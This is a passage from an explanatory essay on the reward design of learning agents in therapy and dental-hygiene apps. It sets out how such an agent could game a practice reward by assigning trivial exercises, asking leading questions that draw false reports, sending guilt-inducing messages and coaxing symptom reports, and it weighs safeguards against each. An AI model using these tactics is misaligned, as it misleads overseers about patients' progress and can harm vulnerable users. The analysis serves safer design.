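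Trella and colleagues left the effect of messages on brushing to a separate analysis. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) later studied the same trial in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*. They examined 1,808 half-days in which a user both received a message and brushed. In 47.6 per cent of them the brushing came first, so the message could not have caused it. If the agent still earned credit for that brushing, its estimates of the messages' effect were less accurate.

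In the team's new trial, the app sends messages with a fixed 50 per cent probability and adapts only their timing. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 planned participants and a completion date of September 2027. According to MedPath, the main outcome is brushing over 19 weeks, measured by the toothbrush. The trial will therefore test the coaching but provide little evidence about the reward formula.

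The Oralytics agent also had few ways to game its reward. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agent chose only whether to send a message, and other software picked the text at random from a fixed library. The agent could not redefine brushing or ask users leading questions about it. A CBT agent that holds conversations and sets exercises has far more ways to game its reward, so its designers need more safeguards.

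### A cap on credit

Suppose Ruth's app credits at most three exercises a week. The agent then gains nothing by filling her week with assignments or by splitting a lunch into ten tasks instead of three. The cap also directs the agent toward users who practice little, because it earns a full point for getting someone from no exercises to one but nothing for getting a keen user from five to six.

But a cap doesn't improve the three exercises that count or make the reports of them honest. The agent can fill the quota with one-minute breathing tasks or three false reports. The quota also becomes a target, so when Ruth recovers in the autumn and stops practising, the agent loses three points a week. Designers could lower the cap during treatment and set it to zero when treatment ends.

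### Exercises and ratings fixed by clinicians

Clinicians could write the list of exercises and rate their difficulty before training starts. The agent could still choose the easiest exercise on the list, but it couldn't invent a trivial one or label slow breathing as exposure, which is what made the difficulty weights ineffective.

The agent will also tend to exploit mistakes in the clinicians' ratings. Suppose they rate 40 exercises and get most of them roughly right, but give a dull worksheet twice the credit it deserves. The agent tries every exercise, learns that the worksheet brings an unusually high reward, and assigns it to everyone. Clinicians should therefore review the exercises the agent assigns most often, because those are the most likely to have inflated ratings.

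A fixed list is also less personal, because no clinician would have written "lunch with the one colleague Ruth likes" in advance. A template such as "eat somewhere you avoid, with someone you trust" could leave the details to Ruth and her therapist. Even with a fixed list, if the agent writes the messages around the exercise, it can still hint that getting as far as the corridor is enough.

### Random checks of reports

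An audit can cancel the reward for false reports even if it checks only a small share of reports. Suppose auditors check one in ten reported exercises at random, and the agent loses 10 points for each checked exercise that did not happen. The agent then gains 1 point when a user makes a false report and loses 1 point on average through the audit.

In the earlier example, a leading question produced 76 per cent yes answers, of which 36 points were false, and a neutral question produced 55 per cent, of which 5 were false. With the audit, the average rewards become

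$$0.76 - 0.1 \times 10 \times 0.36 = 0.40, \qquad 0.55 - 0.1 \times 10 \times 0.05 = 0.50$$

These are the true rates of practice, and the agent now prefers the neutral question. Learning is slower, however, because rare, large penalties make the reward noisy. The agent needs about 4,300 answers to each question to distinguish the two questions as clearly as it could with 100 before.

Audits work only where independent evidence exists. A code at the canteen door can confirm a lunch, but nothing can confirm that Ruth reappraised her sister's cancelled visit. An agent under audit could start to favour exercises that nobody can check, so designers should keep the mix of exercises fixed or compare reports only for the same type of exercise. Sensor errors would make some true reports look false, so the penalty should apply only to the agent, and the app should never accuse Ruth of lying.

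The results of a check also have to reach the learning algorithm. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, MiWaves, in which staff removed fraudulent participants on the first day. Nobody passed this on to the algorithm, and one participant received the decision meant for another. The developers fixed the fault within a day.

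### An outcome measure that can stop training

Designers can also keep one measure away from the agent and use it to decide when to stop training. For Ruth's app, this could be a symptom interview by someone who has no access to the homework records. The designers would stop training if practice rose but symptoms fell no faster than in a group using fixed rules. In principle, this catches every kind of gaming that leaves people no better, including kinds the designers never thought of.

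Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) describes a dental trial in which parents who received text messages about their children's teeth were more likely to report using fluoride toothpaste than parents who received messages on other topics. After two years, trained examiners found no difference in tooth decay between the groups. Either the parents' reports were too favourable or the change in behaviour was too small to matter. In both cases, an agent rewarded for the reported behaviour would have looked successful.

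Outcome measures are slow and need many people. If improvement varies between patients with a standard deviation of 8 points, a study needs about 1,000 users in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference. A smaller harm could go unnoticed for a long time.

Developers can also make the measure less reliable by testing against it repeatedly. Suppose they require a statistically significant benefit, which a useless version has a 5 per cent chance of showing by luck. If they revise the reward after each failure and try again, the chance that at least one of 14 useless versions passes is about 50 per cent. They need new users for each test and a limit on the number of attempts.

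### Practice without a reward for practice

AI-CBT included skill practice in the agent's state but based the reward on step counts and functioning. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) describes a similar setup for addiction, in which an agent chooses among CBT prompts and other messages and can be rewarded for fewer relapses or longer abstinence. An agent rewarded this way gains nothing directly from assigning easy homework or from a patient falsely reporting it as done.

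The agent can, however, game the symptom report, for example by comforting Ruth just before she fills in the questionnaire. Exposure also tends to raise anxiety before lowering it, so an agent rewarded for lowering this week's anxiety might learn to encourage Ruth to stay in the car and avoid the exposure.

Symptoms are also a much noisier signal than practice. In the earlier example, the exposure step improved symptoms by 0.11 points more per week than the breathing exercise. If symptoms vary by 4 points from week to week for other reasons, an agent needs about 24,000 user-weeks of each exercise to detect that advantage clearly. With a reward for completion, it needs only about 12 user-weeks of each to detect that people finish breathing exercises more often. The agent can therefore learn the misleading lesson from about 1/2,000 as much data. Learning this quickly is much of the reason practice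 is appealing as a reward, and also much of the reason it is dangerous.

*Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) uses data from trials that repeatedly randomised the app's actions to build a rule aimed at a later clinical outcome instead of the short-term signal. This approach suits a team that can run a large trial first and then release a fixed policy.

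The new Oralytics trial also uses brushing records to help the app predict when each user will brush, so that it can send a message beforehand. Among the first 20 people to finish, the scheduled time fell within three hours before brushing in 58.8 per cent of cases, compared with 48.8 per cent for the times that users had given. Ruth's app could similarly learn from her records that she now takes lunch at half past twelve. However, better timing doesn't necessarily lead to more practice, and Gullapalli and colleagues found that this approach helped little when routines were irregular.

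The most cautious option is to hide the amount of recorded practice from the agent and use it only for evaluation. The agent then has no incentive to inflate the figure, so it remains a better measure of actual practice. But the agent still needs some other reward, which it can game instead. Developers can also distort the figure through selection. If they build twenty versions and release the one with the most recorded practice, the effect is much the same as training the agent to increase it.

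### One formula and its loopholes

A combined reward for one week could look like this:

$$R = \min\Big(\sum_k w_k y_k,\ 6\Big) - 0.5\max(m-2,\ 0) - 10\sum_k w_k z_k$$

Here y is 1 if the user reports exercise k as done, w is the credit clinicians gave it, m is the number of messages, and z is 1 if an audit finds the report false. Suppose a canteen lunch earns 3, a thought record 2 and a breathing task 1. Ruth does the lunch and the thought record after four messages, so the agent earns 5 − 1 = 4 after the deduction for messages. If it sends three more messages and she also does three breathing tasks, the cap limits the credit to 6 and the deduction rises to 2.5, which leaves 3.5, less than the agent would earn by stopping at four messages.

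But the agent could also put six breathing tasks into two messages and earn a reward of 6, more than it gets for a week in which Ruth faces her colleagues. The designers can prevent this by crediting each type of exercise only once a week, but then the agent earns nothing for a second canteen lunch, even though it might do Ruth a lot of good.

| Safeguard | Gaming it blocks | Gaming it leaves |
|---|---|---|
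| Cost per message | frequent reminders | a few messages that cause guilt |
| Cap on credit | endless assignments, splitting tasks beyond the cap | easy or false exercises below the cap |
| Exercises and ratings fixed by clinicians | invented exercises, false difficulty labels | choosing the easiest or most overrated exercise |
| Random checks | false reports of checkable exercises | a shift to exercises that nobody can check |
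| Held-out outcome that can stop training | large gains in practice without recovery | small or slow harms, repeated attempts to pass |
| Practice in the state, symptoms rewarded | direct profit from inflated practice | coaxed symptom reports, avoidance that brings quick relief |
| Practice for evaluation only | training the agent to inflate practice | gaming of whatever the reward is, selection by developers |

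### Harm when every report is true

Pressure to practise can hurt people even when every report is accurate and every exercise is worthwhile. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Larry Beutler and colleagues found that patients who tend to resist direction improved more when therapy was less directive. That finding concerns therapists. An app's reminders might have a similar effect, or might deepen guilt in depressed users, but this is conjecture. The possibility is serious because guilt is already a symptom of depression. A penalty for each message offers little protection, since the agent would incur the same penalty for "I'm counting on you" as for a neutral reminder.

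The evidence on assigning too much homework is mostly clinical opinion, such as Dobson's warning about perfectionists. Capping the reward removes the agent's incentive to overload these patients, but a perfectionist could still treat three assigned exercises as a minimum and do nine.

It is also conjecture that an agent would neglect people who rarely comply, such as the children with ADHD in Pine and colleagues' sample. As a hypothetical example, if 75 users do four exercises a week and 25 do one, an agent might raise the larger group to six and drive the smaller group to none. Average practice would rise from 3.25 to 4.5 exercises even though a quarter of the users had stopped. If each user's credit were capped at three exercises a week, the average reward would instead fall from 2.5 to 2.25, so in this example the agent would lose reward by neglecting the smaller group.

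Designers can also look at the users who are doing worst. When choosing the cost weights, Trella and colleagues considered both average brushing and the brushing of the user at the 25th percentile. In simulations based on the trial, they found that a single policy shared by all users served those doing worst about as well as separate policies did. That result is for toothbrushing with 140 decisions per person, and homework may differ.

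Some people also repeat an exercise for reassurance. A man with health anxiety might fill in a thought record each time his heart skips a beat. He weighs the evidence carefully, feels better for an hour, and repeats this six times a day. The app records excellent practice, but the exercise may have become a compulsion.

Laboratory evidence makes this plausible. Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt reported in 2003 that when healthy people repeatedly checked a virtual gas stove, their memory of the last check stayed accurate but they trusted it less. Breathing exercises raise a similar concern. In a trial of CBT for panic disorder published in 2000, Norman Schmidt and colleagues tested whether breathing training would make recovery less complete, since some patients might prefer it to facing their fear. Most of their results suggested that the training made no difference, but a few suggested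 that it did harm. Neither study tested thought records or an app, so the man's case remains conjecture.

A cap wouldn't help him, because he needs no encouragement to continue. The app should check whether a user is repeating the same exercise on the same worry at shorter and shorter intervals. If so, it should give the agent no credit for the repeats and alert a clinician, because more reassurance from the chatbot could become part of the ritual.

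### The case against any practice reward

Critics can accept every safeguard above and still reject the approach, because each added term is another proxy. The cap stands for "enough practice", the clinicians' ratings for benefit, and the message cost for annoyance. Someone has to guess each number, and an agent that tries thousands of variations will find where the guesses are wrong. The six breathing tasks got past two safeguards at once, and the repair created a new fault. A longer formula may even be more dangerous than a plain count, because its designers trust it more and have more trouble seeing how it fails.

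Oralytics supports this argument, although it had a sensor, a simple behaviour and an agent with only two choices. Its cost term rests on assumed thresholds, and good brushing is a proxy for healthy teeth. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that rewards in digital health are often short-term behavioural proxies, and treats their effect on lasting health as a separate question. Homework is also harder to reward than brushing, because a skipped exercise can be a sign that the plan was wrong.

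An agent that learns needs some reward to learn from, and the usual alternatives to practice are worse. Engagement and satisfaction are proxies too, and they are further from recovery. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes an app that encourages people to choose food with less salt. Its agent earns a reward if the user engages with the app within 30 minutes of a decision point, such as arriving at a grocery store, but the user can open the app and still buy salty food. The equivalent for Ruth would be to reward the agent when she reads its message about the canteen, while a practice reward would at least depend on whether she had lunch there. Trials with and without homework give some reason to think that practice contributes to recovery, whereas Lenhard and colleagues found no link between activity on a platform and improvement.

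This reply is persuasive when the alternative is an agent that maximises time in the app or star ratings, but much weaker when the alternative is an app that doesn't learn from its users. A clinician can write a rule such as "after a skipped exercise, ask what got in the way and offer a smaller step", and researchers can test it in a trial. Such an app will miss some of what would suit Ruth, but it also won't learn that she says yes more easily when it sounds disappointed. A learning agent with a practice reward has to produce more recovery than those fixed rules to justify the added risk.
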